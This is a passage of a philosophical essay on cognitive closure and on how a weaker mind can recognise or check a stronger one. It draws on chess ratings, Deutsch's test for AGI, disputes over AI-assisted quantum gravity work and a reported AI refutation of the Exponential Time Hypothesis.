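The comparison with dogs is harder to dismiss, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, likens it to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid inferred that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways, such as having moons and getting light from the sun. The resemblance made the idea reasonable to take seriously but not certain, and it gave no indication of which planet to look at. Similarly, the limits of dogs may be a reason to suspect that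 people have limits too, but they give no indication of whether consciousness is beyond us.

### Whether understanding a question is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that the comparison with dogs leaves out language. A dog can't work out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask each other questions, think about them and improve them. McGinn asks us to believe in questions that we understand but whose answers we never could, and nothing about dogs suggests that such questions exist.

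The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and says that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers. This is plausible for yes-or-no questions, since someone who understands "Is there a largest prime?" knows what each answer would mean. It is less plausible for questions that ask how or why. A four-year-old understands "Why is the sky blue?" well enough to ask it, but she wouldn't understand an answer about how air scatters light of different wavelengths. She can learn the physics later, so she is not cognitively closed to the answer, but understanding the question does not by itself enable her to understand the answer.

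In another argument, Dennett imagines a library containing every possible book of up to 500 pages. He says one of the books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in short, grammatical English sentences, and people could read it if they can in principle understand every such sentence. But even the best book might not be good enough, just as the best map of London that fits on a postage stamp would not help anyone find a particular house. A person can also understand each sentence of a long argument without seeing why the conclusion follows.

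Demircioglu replies by separating two kinds of closure in animals. In linguistic closure, an animal can't grasp something because it can't understand questions about it, while non-linguistic closure doesn't depend on whether it understands any questions. McGinn remarked that a monkey's mind may be open to something that a rat's is closed to, and Demircioglu notes that Dennett himself says much the same about chimpanzees and dogs. None of these animals can ask a question in words, so a lack of language can't explain why one grasps something that another doesn't. At least some of their limits must therefore have another cause, and people might have such limits too, even though they can talk.

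This seems right, and it restores the modest version of the argument. Demircioglu also observes that someone can understand a question about something while knowing almost nothing about it. Anyone who can ask what physicists mean by "space-time", for example, has understood a question about space-time. But he finds it unclear which kind of closure McGinn has in mind for consciousness, McGinn's main example, so the reply doesn't settle whether McGinn is right about it. A second paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), also defends McGinn against Kriegel on consciousness.

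### Stating a theory and making sense of it

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses representational closure, in which people can't state the true theory of something, with psychological closure, in which they can state it but can never find it intelligible. A theory can be intelligible but false, like Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the Earth, which astronomers understood perfectly well. Vlerick and Boudry argue that we can also have a true theory that never makes sense to us.

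McGinn claims that the correct theory of consciousness is out of our reach, which would be a case of representational closure. But much of his evidence is that consciousness feels hard to understand. He writes that it is "numbingly difficult to make sense of", and that the head spins when we think about it. Vlerick and Boudry reply that scientists might find the true theory even if it still makes our heads spin.

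They are right that bewilderment proves very little, but they go too far when they say that McGinn's arguments concern only psychological closure. McGinn argues that neither introspection nor the study of brains could lead us to the missing property. That argument is about whether people could form the concept at all, so if it worked, it would establish representational closure. It fails because, as Pérez says, scientists have other ways of forming concepts.

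Quantum mechanics, the theory of how very small things behave, is the best test of the distinction. Physicists give each way in which something can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. To find the probability that it will happen, they add up the amplitudes and square the result. (In general the amplitudes are complex numbers, and physicists square the size of the total.) Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with an amplitude of 1/2 for one and −1/2 for the other. If only one route is open, the chance that the particle arrives is

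(1/2)² = 1/4.

If both routes are open, it is

(1/2 − 1/2)² = 0.

Opening a second route has stopped the particle from arriving. Anyone can do this sum, and experiments confirm predictions of this kind with great accuracy. But it is very hard to see how an extra route could have this effect. The physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics."

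Boudry and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for mysterians. If people are cognitively closed to the quantum world, they can still have an extremely accurate theory of it and build devices that depend on that theory, so closure is much less of a limit than McGinn suggested. If people aren't closed to it, then their bewilderment about consciousness is weak evidence that they are closed to consciousness.

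McGinn could answer that the two cases differ, because physicists have a successful theory, even if it bewilders them, and nobody has one for consciousness. That is true, and the success of quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a theory of consciousness. But Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn has failed to show that people are closed to the answer.

Some psychological closure isn't serious. For example, nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but we can still count its corners and edges. If you drag a square through a third dimension to make a cube, the 4 corners at the start and the 4 at the end give the cube 8 corners. If you drag a cube through a fourth dimension, you get a tesseract with 8 + 8 = 16 corners. It has 32 edges: 12 from the starting cube, 12 from the finishing cube and 8 traced out by the moving corners. Someone who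 follows this can explain why the answer is 32 and work out the number of edges in the five-dimensional version, so she understands the tesseract even though she can't picture it.

The computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, an example from The Conversation, is at the other end of the range. It announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, and nobody knows what this means. If the true theory of consciousness were like that, people would have it without understanding anything. Quantum mechanics is much closer to the tesseract, because physicists can explain how its parts fit together and apply it to new problems.

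Boudry and colleagues add that intuition improves with practice. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, even for simple results. An expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before she can say why, and knows roughly what result a calculation should give before she does it. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that people once found it just as strange that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

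Mysterians interpret this history differently. Newton's theory of gravity implied that the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, which Newton thought absurd. In an essay on chomsky.info, Chomsky says Newton spent the rest of his life looking for a way around this absurdity but never committed himself to one. Another of Chomsky's essays, *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), takes its title from David Hume, who wrote that Newton had shown the faults of the mechanical picture of the world and so returned nature's "ultimate secrets" to obscurity. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn writes that people can get used to mysteries, "but they do not go away". He also distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what it is about.

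That last distinction is fair, and people do sometimes mistake familiarity for understanding. But physicists did not merely get used to Newton's puzzle. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, removed it more than two centuries after it had troubled Newton. In Einstein's theory, a massive body bends the space-time around it, and changes in its gravity spread outwards no faster than light, so there is no longer an instant pull across empty space to explain. The theory does raise puzzles of its own.

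### What tools can add

McGinn compares our minds with our bodies. People walk easily and can learn to swim, but they shouldn't even try to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks mysterians make the same mistake about thinking, because they judge what people can understand by what a brain can do without help.

Instruments are the simplest kind of help. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but a detector can turn it into an image or a number that people can read. Nobody can hold the whole climate in mind, but scientists can write equations for its parts and have a computer work out the consequences. Mathematics also lets people reason about things they can't imagine, such as a four-dimensional cube. And a scientific community can understand more than any one of its members.

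Metaphors help people understand strange ideas, and one metaphor can build on another. To explain how a planet stays in orbit, Newton imagined a cannonball fired from a high mountain so fast that it kept falling towards the Earth without ever hitting it. More than two centuries later, once the solar system was familiar, Ernest Rutherford could use it as a model of the atom, with electrons going round a nucleus. The model was wrong in important ways, but students still learn it first and study its failures on the way to a better theory.

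McGinn might say that tools like these only add power, while consciousness calls for a different way of thinking. Vlerick replies that tools can also change how people think. For example, Kant believed that people could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics and earlier physics to produce a theory in which they are neither.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, because people now understand it with nearly the same biology. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a fixed range of sums, while people may be like universal computers.

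This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what people will never understand, but a weaker reason to think that they can understand everything. The story mentions only things that people did eventually understand, because nobody can list the others. A process can also go on for ever without reaching everything, just as counting in twos from 2 always gives new numbers but never reaches 7. So even if Boudry and colleagues are right that people can keep combining their tools in new ways without any fixed limit, it doesn't follow that the combinations will cover every truth. They accept that some parts of reality may never be open to us.

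### Slowing down instead of stopping

Mysterians usually write as if science will one day reach a point where it can go no further. Boudry and colleagues think it more likely that each new result will take more work than the last, without further progress ever becoming impossible. The physicist Max Planck similarly wrote that every advance makes the next task harder, so scientists have to divide up the work more and more.

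Increasing difficulty could stop people almost as effectively as an absolute limit on what they can understand. Suppose the first discovery in some field takes one person a year, and each one after that takes twice as much work as the one before. The tenth discovery takes 512 years of work, which a large laboratory could manage in a few years. The thirtieth takes about 537 million years of work. No discovery in the series is impossible, so this wouldn't be cognitive closure, but the later ones would remain unmade unless somebody found a way to make them that took less work.

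Scientists in this position would also find it hard to tell whether they had reached a permanent limit. If they had worked on a question for fifty years without answering it, then for all they knew, they might need another five hundred years, or one new idea.

### Telling a permanent limit from an unsolved problem

A long record of failure is the most obvious evidence for a limit. McGinn himself calls it "suggestive but scarcely conclusive". Philosophers argued for centuries about what matter is made of and how the universe began, and Pérez points out that science has since answered questions of this kind. Failure is stronger evidence when many able people have tried many different methods, but much of the relevant work on consciousness is recent, and the methods are still changing.

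*Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) reports another of Chomsky's suggestions, that agreement among scientists is a sign that the science-forming faculty is at work. If so, a subject on which investigators never agree might be beyond that faculty. This test can go wrong in both directions, since most astronomers agreed with Ptolemy for more than a thousand years, and biologists disagreed about heredity until they had the evidence to settle it.

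Vlerick sets a much higher standard. He says that proving people are closed to some truth would require showing that no possible tool could help, including tools nobody has invented. Mathematicians have occasionally proved something like this. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, a problem people had worked on since ancient times. He could prove this because the rules define exactly which steps are allowed, but we have no similar list of the steps a human mind can take. His proof also covers only those two tools. The ancient Greeks already knew how to divide any angle into three equal parts using a ruler with two marks on it.

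Boudry and colleagues also object that, to show that people can never explain consciousness, McGinn would have to know a good deal about consciousness, human minds, and why the two don't match. But on his own theory, people can't know what he would need to know about consciousness. He can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that closure is the best explanation of our failures so far. He would then have to show that closure explains them better than the difficulty of the subject does, which he hasn't done.

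Vlerick's standard is reasonable for a proof, but weaker evidence could still make a limit probable. The most informative evidence would come from comparing minds. We know that dogs cannot understand prime numbers because we understand them and can watch dogs fail to learn about them. For similar evidence about people, we would need another mind that had the answer to some question, and a way to verify that answer. If generations of gifted students then failed to understand it despite good teaching and every available tool, we could reasonably conclude that people probably never would, although the teaching might still be at fault.

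There may also be truths that people can't even ask about. The Conversation accepts that we can't rule these out, but calls it arrogant to presume that some of them will always remain unknown. That seems too harsh, because one can think such truths are likely to exist without claiming to know what they are. If they exist, our failure to grasp them might not trouble us, just as dogs aren't puzzled by prime numbers.

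## What a weaker mind can know about a stronger one

Dogs aren't puzzled by prime numbers, but they notice people and treat us as social creatures something like themselves. Ants seem not to notice us even that much. An essay on "Lockhart's problem" in The Philosophers' Magazine uses this comparison to raise a worry about minds above our own. We would recognise other beings as more intelligent if they were to us as we are to five-year-olds, but if they were to us as we are to ants, we might not know that they were intelligent, or even that they were there.

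The essay also describes a case in between, where we can tell that a creature is an impressive thinker but can't describe its thoughts. The author feels this way about some mathematicians and economists. The philosopher Donald Davidson had suggested that this is impossible, because if we can't tell what something is thinking, we can't tell that it is thinking. The essay responds with an example of a chain of four people. A five-year-old knows that an ordinary adult understands things she doesn't. The adult knows the same about a genius, and the genius knows that somebody who sounds insane is making sense. Through the adult and the genius, the child can learn that this person is making sense, even if she couldn't understand what the person says.

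The chain works only if everyone judges correctly. If each of the three judgements has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The child also has to take the last two judgements on trust. She would be better off if she could learn something about the stronger minds herself.

### Knowing who will win

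The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to decide what the character does next, and can't come up with an idea that only the character is clever enough to have.

Vinge's principle is the claim that you cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, because if you could, you would be as capable as it is. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. The example appears in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote many of the site's entries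 on that subject.

A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue made by working through its program on paper. That is true, for the reason Turing gave. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of the search. So the principle is about what people can predict in the time they have, without running the program. It also fails in very simple games, where the weaker player may already know the best move. And being unable to predict something doesn't show that it is more intelligent, since nobody can predict a roll of the dice.

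Yudkowsky's main point is that people can still predict the result. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would search for winning moves and had good reason to think it would win. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

You can expect a stronger player to beat you without being able to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Your forecast for the next move in any given position is therefore the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 2 per cent chance, you have probably overlooked something and your position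 is worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks.

The difference comes from what you already know about Deep Blue. Its programmers knew how it chose its moves, and everyone else knew that it had beaten strong players. Someone with neither kind of information who saw an unfamiliar program make a bizarre move could not tell whether the move was brilliant or a blunder until the game was over.

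### The air-conditioner blueprint

A chess player who fails to foresee a strong move can often see why it was strong once it has been played. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* claims that if an AI system knows things about the world that we don't, we might not recognise its solution to a problem even if we saw it in advance. It compares us to somebody in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner.

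An air conditioner evaporates a liquid inside a coil, which takes heat from the room, and then compresses the vapour so that it releases the heat outdoors. A good engineer in the eleventh century might have known that a wet cloth cools as it dries. But he would have known nothing about electric motors and had no theory of heat to explain why anyone would compress a vapour, so he couldn't have told a real blueprint for an air conditioner from an equally complicated fake.

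If somebody gave him a working air conditioner, though, he could switch it on and off on different hot days and ask visitors which room was cooler. He would soon verify that it cools rooms without understanding how, and he would have good grounds for thinking that its designer knew things he didn't. So watching the machine work answers a large part of the worry.

Trying out a machine can't help with a decision that people have to make before the machine exists. Testing an air conditioner carries little risk, because if it fails, the room stays hot. But suppose an AI designs a microbe to wipe out a wheat disease, and nobody can recall the microbe after releasing it. A small trial in a sealed greenhouse would provide some evidence, but people would have to decide whether to release the microbe in the fields before they could see what happened there.

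The engineer will also notice only the effects he thinks to look for. From the early 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators, and later air conditioners, with chemicals called CFCs, which seemed safe because they didn't catch fire or poison anyone. In 1974, after people had watched these machines work for more than forty years, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

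Yudkowsky thinks we can sometimes recognise intelligence without knowing what it is being used for. If we found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, which carry electricity without losing any of it as heat, we could guess that the cables were an efficient way to move power. We might conclude that the builders were cleverer than us without learning what the power was for.

This is plausible for us because we know what a superconductor is. The eleventh-century engineer would have mistaken it for very cold rope. Good design is also ambiguous evidence of a superior mind. A heart valve is better than most of what engineers can make, yet it was produced by natural selection, which involves no thought. Even if the aliens designed their machine deliberately, they might have been no cleverer than us but spent ten thousand years improving it.

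### Two opponents who look the same from below

Chess ratings make it possible to work out how much a weak player can learn from her own defeats. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the weaker player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. If the players are equal, the gap is 0, and each expects 1/(1 + 1), or half a point.

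A chess club player might be rated 1500, while the best human players are rated around 2800 and the strongest programs around 3600. She is 1,300 rating points below the human champion, so her expected score against him is 1/(1 + 10^3.25), or about 0.0006 points a game. She is 2,100 rating points below the program.

| Opponent's rating | Her expected score per game | Games she must play to expect one point |
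|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 2800 | 0.0006 | about 1,800 |
| 3600 | 0.000006 | about 178,000 |

The program is far stronger than the champion, but she will almost certainly lose every game she plays against either. Suppose she plays one of them online without knowing which, and never gets a draw. She would have to lose about 5,300 games in a row before the chance of such a run against the champion fell to one in twenty. At ten games a day, that would take nearly a year and a half. Both opponents are too strong for her own games to be a useful test of which is stronger.

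These figures are rough, because the formula is a model that nobody has tested over 178,000 games. Programs also get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so a program's 3600 may not be on quite the same scale as a person's 2800. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a player who loses every game to both opponents can't rank them by her results.

She can rank them easily if they play each other. The gap between them is 800 rating points, so the champion's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.01 points a game, and the program's is about 0.99, or 9.9 over ten games. If the two were equal, the chance that the program would win all ten would be less than one in a thousand. She can follow the match without understanding any of the moves, as long as she knows the rules well enough to recognise checkmate.

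Players in between would also help. Someone could find five players whose ratings divide the 2,100 points between her and the program into six steps of 350. At each step, the weaker player should score about one point in every eight or nine games, so a few dozen games would be enough to show who was better. This resembles the chain from the child to the apparently insane person, but nobody has to trust anyone's opinion because all the scores are public.

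The club player therefore needs to know the goal and be able to tell whether it has been met. This explains the difference between ants and five-year-olds better than the size of the gap does. By the Elo formula, the gap between the club player and the program is enormous, yet she can easily see it. Ants can't see the gap between themselves and us because they don't know what we are trying to do or whether we have done it.

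The Philosophers' Magazine essay makes this more exact with the idea of "asking power". One creature has more asking power than another if it can distinguish possibilities that the other can't. A week-old puppy drinking cow's milk from a vet's bottle can't tell that anything is unusual. At six months he can tell whether a ball is there, and he will search the grass for it. To judge whether a goal has been met, a creature must at least be able to tell success from failure, so the older puppy could learn which of two people is better at finding lost balls, but not which is better at algebra.

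People can also be wrong about whether they have explained something. The author imagines physicists who explain dark matter, the unseen mass that seems to hold galaxies together, by proposing a new physical process. Their theory passes every test they can devise and becomes common knowledge, but it is false, and the true explanation differs in ways they could never detect. They would be as contented as the well-fed puppy. The true theory would do no better on their tests, so if a stronger mind offered it to them, they might reasonably keep their own.

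### Deutsch's test

The test that David Deutsch accepted in September 2025 was also about physics. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the publisher Axel Springer's headquarters in Berlin on 24 September. His host asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

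Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. In his example, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model could also tell the story of how it did so, what problems it was thinking about, and why it chose to work on them. Asked whether that would show that the model was an artificial general intelligence, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

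In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He describes thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations", and says science starts when somebody sees a problem. A pocket calculator can give the right answer to a sum, but it didn't decide that the sum was worth doing. Deutsch wants more from a machine than a correct theory. It should also have found the problem for itself, guessed at explanations and criticised them.

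So Deutsch's test is mainly about what kind of mind the machine has, and only partly about how capable it is. A machine that solved quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would have outdone every living physicist, but it might still fail the test. A student who has chosen her own essay topic and can explain why has the kind of story Deutsch means, even though she has solved nothing that others couldn't. She doesn't have to solve quantum gravity first, so the unsolved problem is probably there to rule out copying, since the machine can't have looked up an answer that nobody has written down.

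The story is harder to check. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing, including scientists' memoirs, and could write a convincing account of its curiosity whether or not it had been curious. People also make up such stories, but the judges could at least compare a machine's story with a record of its work.

Windows Central also objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at many other things. Deutsch could reply that anything able to create a new explanation that deep could in principle create any other. But this assumes that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, which he himself calls a guess.

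### When nobody agrees on the score

Altman's question took for granted that the model "really did solve it". A physicist points out how much that assumes in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026). A valid proof settles a question in mathematics, but a physical theory has to agree with observation. Einstein's theory of gravity correctly accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, that astronomers had already measured. It also predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate implied, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to check. Physicists have been waiting for decades for an experiment that could choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, two existing approaches to quantum gravity.

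Fourteen months after the conversation in Berlin, physicists had a real case to argue about. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026), a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity for spacetime without matter. The paper is 83 pages long and includes no experimental test, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026). In the paper's acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran credits OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with help on several calculations and proofs but doesn't specify which steps came from the model.

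Oppenheim replied the next day, in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. He had asked a group of AI agents running on Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to list the known obstacles to one and check how the paper dealt with each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the field well enough to be confident of the conclusion, but he says he didn't check every detail of the agents' work, and he has a rival theory.

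Others disagreed about the paper's value. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that the mathematician Peter Woit dismissed it as worthless, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought it contained what would once have been years of work. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), the blogger also consulted Claude, remarking that nobody has time to read papers any more, and concluded that important issues had to be settled before anyone could claim success.

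Within two days, some of these specialists were using one AI to judge work that another had helped produce. This can save a lot of effort, and a specialist can check any particular mistake the AI points out. But if he accepts its overall verdict without checking, he needs some reason to think this AI is a good judge, which is the original problem again.

Oppenheim's better suggestion is that physicists should agree on tests that any proposed theory must pass. For example, a theory of quantum gravity should reduce to general relativity at large scales, and it should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting its possible microscopic states. A physicist who has no idea how to solve quantum gravity can still apply these tests. The tests are more useful for rejecting theories than for confirming them, because a wrong theory could pass them all. Mathematicians can use a program to check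 every step of a formal proof, but Oppenheim notes that physics has no equivalent.

Even if the theory turned out to be correct, GPT-6 Astra would not have passed Deutsch's test, because Chandrasekaran does the parts of the work that Deutsch cares about most. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the AI agents calculate, try other approaches and revise arguments.

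It would also be hard to check a machine's account against the record. Chandrasekaran's work with the model came to about 400 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is 300 million words, or 3,000 books of 100,000 words each. Reading all of it at two books a week would take nearly 29 years, though much of it is probably the same text processed repeatedly.

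Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that is much easier to score. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Physicists could check the answer quickly because they already know the theory. For the same reason, a correct answer wouldn't show that the AI could discover anything people can't, although it might show that the AI was much faster than Einstein.

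### Whether there is a level to be beyond

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, though all these comparisons, from ants to Einstein, suggest they can. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Turning that ability into a single number would require sorting every possible task into types and deciding how much each type should count, and there is no correct way to do either. Two methods that seem equally reasonable might give the same system very different scores.

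Using human beings as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it would favour us by excluding tasks we can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water, as some fish can, or working out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't solve it either. It weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and that length, and therefore the weight, depends on the choice of programming language.

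Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may label nearly every image correctly and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think this proves that the system is stupid, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about an AI's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test. The test may be informative about people because those who solve its puzzles well tend to do well at certain other things, but the same pattern may not hold for machines.

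Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single scale is the correct one. The choice of weights would stop mattering only if an AI became better than people at every task. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from machines, but their argument about scales doesn't depend on that forecast.

Until then, we need to name the ability we are comparing when we call something "beyond its own level". The program is beyond the club player's level at chess, and we can say by how much. It makes less sense to ask whether GPT-6 Astra is beyond Oppenheim's level overall, because it can calculate much faster than he can, while he may be better at noticing that a proof assumes what it is supposed to show. A judge who is weaker overall, on some reasonable weighting of abilities, may be stronger at the skill the judging requires.

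This also changes the worry about ants. If minds don't stand on a single ladder, we could find a mind hard to recognise because its abilities were unfamiliar, even if it wasn't far above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention octopuses, whose lives are so different from ours that we find it hard to understand their goals. When an octopus ignores a puzzle in its tank, a scientist may not be able to tell whether it has failed or was never trying.

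## How a limited checker can test an unlimited prover

Success is easier to judge in a puzzle with written rules than in an octopus, because everybody knows what counts as success. To check a finished Sudoku, you make sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the printed clues. Somebody who has never solved a hard Sudoku can do this in a few minutes. Finding the solution can take much longer, because it may mean guessing a digit, following the consequences, and starting again when two 7s turn up in one column.

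Computer scientists study how this gap grows as puzzles get larger. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, for grids of any size, because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time can check an answer by solving the problem itself.

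A "no" answer may not have a short proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the same data can add up the distances and confirm that the trip is 855,597 units long. Checking that no shorter trip exists was much harder. By June 2003, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. They took until May 2004 to close the 69-unit gap, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

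### Whether finding is really harder than checking

Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, so that finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. They write this conjecture as P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it. If it is false, people will still be able to check answers just as they do now. But a computer could then also find any answer of this kind in polynomial time, so there might be less reason to ask a cleverer mind for one. (Polynomial time can still be hopelessly long, because the hundredth power of a problem's length is polynomial too.)

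The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. We can picture 3-SAT as a panel of n switches, each on or off, with rules about how to set them. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the panel obeys the rule if at least one of those switches is in its named position. One rule might require switch 4 to be on or switch 9 to be off. The problem is to decide whether any setting obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are 2^100 settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the work needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed number δ greater than zero. If δ were 1/10, every ten extra switches would double the work.

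On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had refuted this hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October. Its algorithm counts the settings that obey all the rules, in a time of roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ. Hours later Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof, which its own model had found on the same day, as Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports.

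*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a puzzle small enough to do by hand. The puzzle has three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, you can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore adds an imaginary dial, T, which gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. The puzzle is unchanged when T is 0, but when T is 1 the rules have no switches in common, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For any T, the calculation gives 5 − 2T, a straight line. The algorithm works out the line's height and slope at T = 1 and follows it back to T = 0, where the height is 5.

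A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program test every step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, this check covers a slightly weaker result that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review and have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. The reviewers had not finished by 7 November, when a news site published *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

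In the meantime, specialists have described the result in different ways. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions only a claim to refute it. The refutation is probably right, given the machine check and the two separate announcements.

If it is right, researchers will have to revise a good deal of theory. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, mostly to argue that no fast method exists for some other problem. But Brunner and colleagues show that many of these arguments still hold in a slightly weaker form if they rest instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. This conjecture implies, for instance, that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in time 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms are much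 slower than that.

The new algorithms also narrow the general gap between finding an answer and checking it. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that if one machine can check an answer in t steps, another can find one in the time given by the earlier formula, with t in place of n. That time is still far from polynomial, so the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Eurasia Review notes that a claimed proof of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP, from November 2026, doesn't settle it either.

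The practical effect is even smaller. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, a puzzle would need about 10^126 switches before the general formula promised to beat a search through all the settings. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. In AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo says the result doesn't threaten computer security, though later work based on it might force people to strengthen their encryption.

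### Questions that a prover cannot bluff

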